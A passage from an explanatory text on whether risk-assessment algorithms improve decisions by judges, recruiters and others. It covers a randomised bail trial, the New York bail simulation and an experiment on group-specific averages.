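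Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment and have published preliminary results. They asked 1,241 people online to guess how well others had done on a mathematics test, and paid them for accuracy. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles giving a test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for similar people. This average covered both sexes for some participants, chosen at random, and only the test-taker's own sex for the others.

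Women had done slightly better than men. With the combined averages, participants guessed that men had done better. With separate averages, the difference between their guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. These guesses were more equal but still didn't give the women full credit for their better scores.

The finding matches the theory's prediction but gives less support to its explanation. Participants who saw the combined averages gave about equal ratings to men and women of similar age and education. Their overall error seems to have come from misunderstanding how education relates to test scores in each sex, since fewer of the women had degrees. The experiment therefore supports giving people separate figures in this task, but it does not show that those figures overcame a prejudice against women.

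People can also follow a prediction too readily. When Cowgill told recruiters what the algorithm had recommended, they chose to defer to it. This did little harm in his data, because combining the two judgements put nearly all the weight on the algorithm's. The surgeons' answers about lung cancer show how strongly a number can influence an expert, since the patient was the same and the reading changed only because a different equation was used.

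A further risk is that a judge may overrule a model more often for one group than for another, just as the nurse in the invented hospital might take some patients' flags less seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a court which stores the recommendations can see every case in which a judge overruled the algorithm. The court still won't know whether the judge was right, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

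### A randomised trial with a judge

Randomly deciding when a judge sees a risk score gets round part of this problem. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 130 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 590 |
| Jailed | 300 | 280 |

Cases were randomly assigned a score or no score, so about the same number of people in each column would offend if released. With the score, the judge released 10 fewer people who would offend and 30 more who would not. The judge therefore made 40 fewer mistakes, a difference we can calculate even though nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have offended.

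*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a real trial of this kind. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risks posed by people awaiting trial. The assessment's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from a trial of the same assessment found that giving it to the judge made little difference.

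Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judge. Both the assessment and a large language model did worse than the judge alone. This comparison is harder than the first because an algorithm would release without bail some people for whom the judge had required it, and the trial doesn't show how they would have behaved. So the researchers must work with a range of possible error rates for the algorithm instead of a single figure.

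### The New York bail study

Algorithms did much better in an earlier study of bail in New York City, which Kleinberg and colleagues summarise. In a simulation, the court jailed the defendants whom an algorithm ranked as most likely to miss court. The city could have jailed 42% fewer people this way without any increase in failures to appear. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most.

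Judges know things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court or whether his family has come. The defendants they jailed may therefore have been riskier than released defendants with the same records. If so, an algorithm trained only on released defendants would underestimate the risk of those in jail, and releasing them would go worse than the simulation predicted. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal depends on the same hidden information.

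The researchers replied with a comparison that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, while strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. From the 90 released by the lenient judges, the algorithm selects the 10 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed instead. If 6 of those 10 had failed to appear, 80 people remain free and 12 of them fail to appear, 3 fewer than under the strict judges. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the algorithm never releases anyone whom a judge had jailed.

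In the real data, too, the algorithm did better than the stricter judges on this test, which is good evidence that it ranked defendants more accurately than they did. The 42% is less certain, because the algorithm reaches it only by releasing people whom the judges jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also reflect aims other than preventing missed court dates, such as sparing someone who would lose a job or the care of a child.

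Part of an algorithm's advantage may be its consistency. In Cowgill's theory, removing random variation improves decisions even when the people who made them had no prejudice. But consistency also means that a flaw in an algorithm affects everyone with the same recorded features, whereas a defendant who gets a harsh judge one day might have gotten a lenient one the next.

The New York result and the later trial can both be correct. They concerned different algorithms in different courts, and the Public Safety Assessment may rank defendants less accurately than the New York algorithm did. The New York simulation also assumed that the court would follow the algorithm's recommendations. In the trial, the judge was free to ignore the recommendations, and receiving them did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. A city that gave its judges an excellent algorithm as advice could therefore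 get much less than the simulated 42%.
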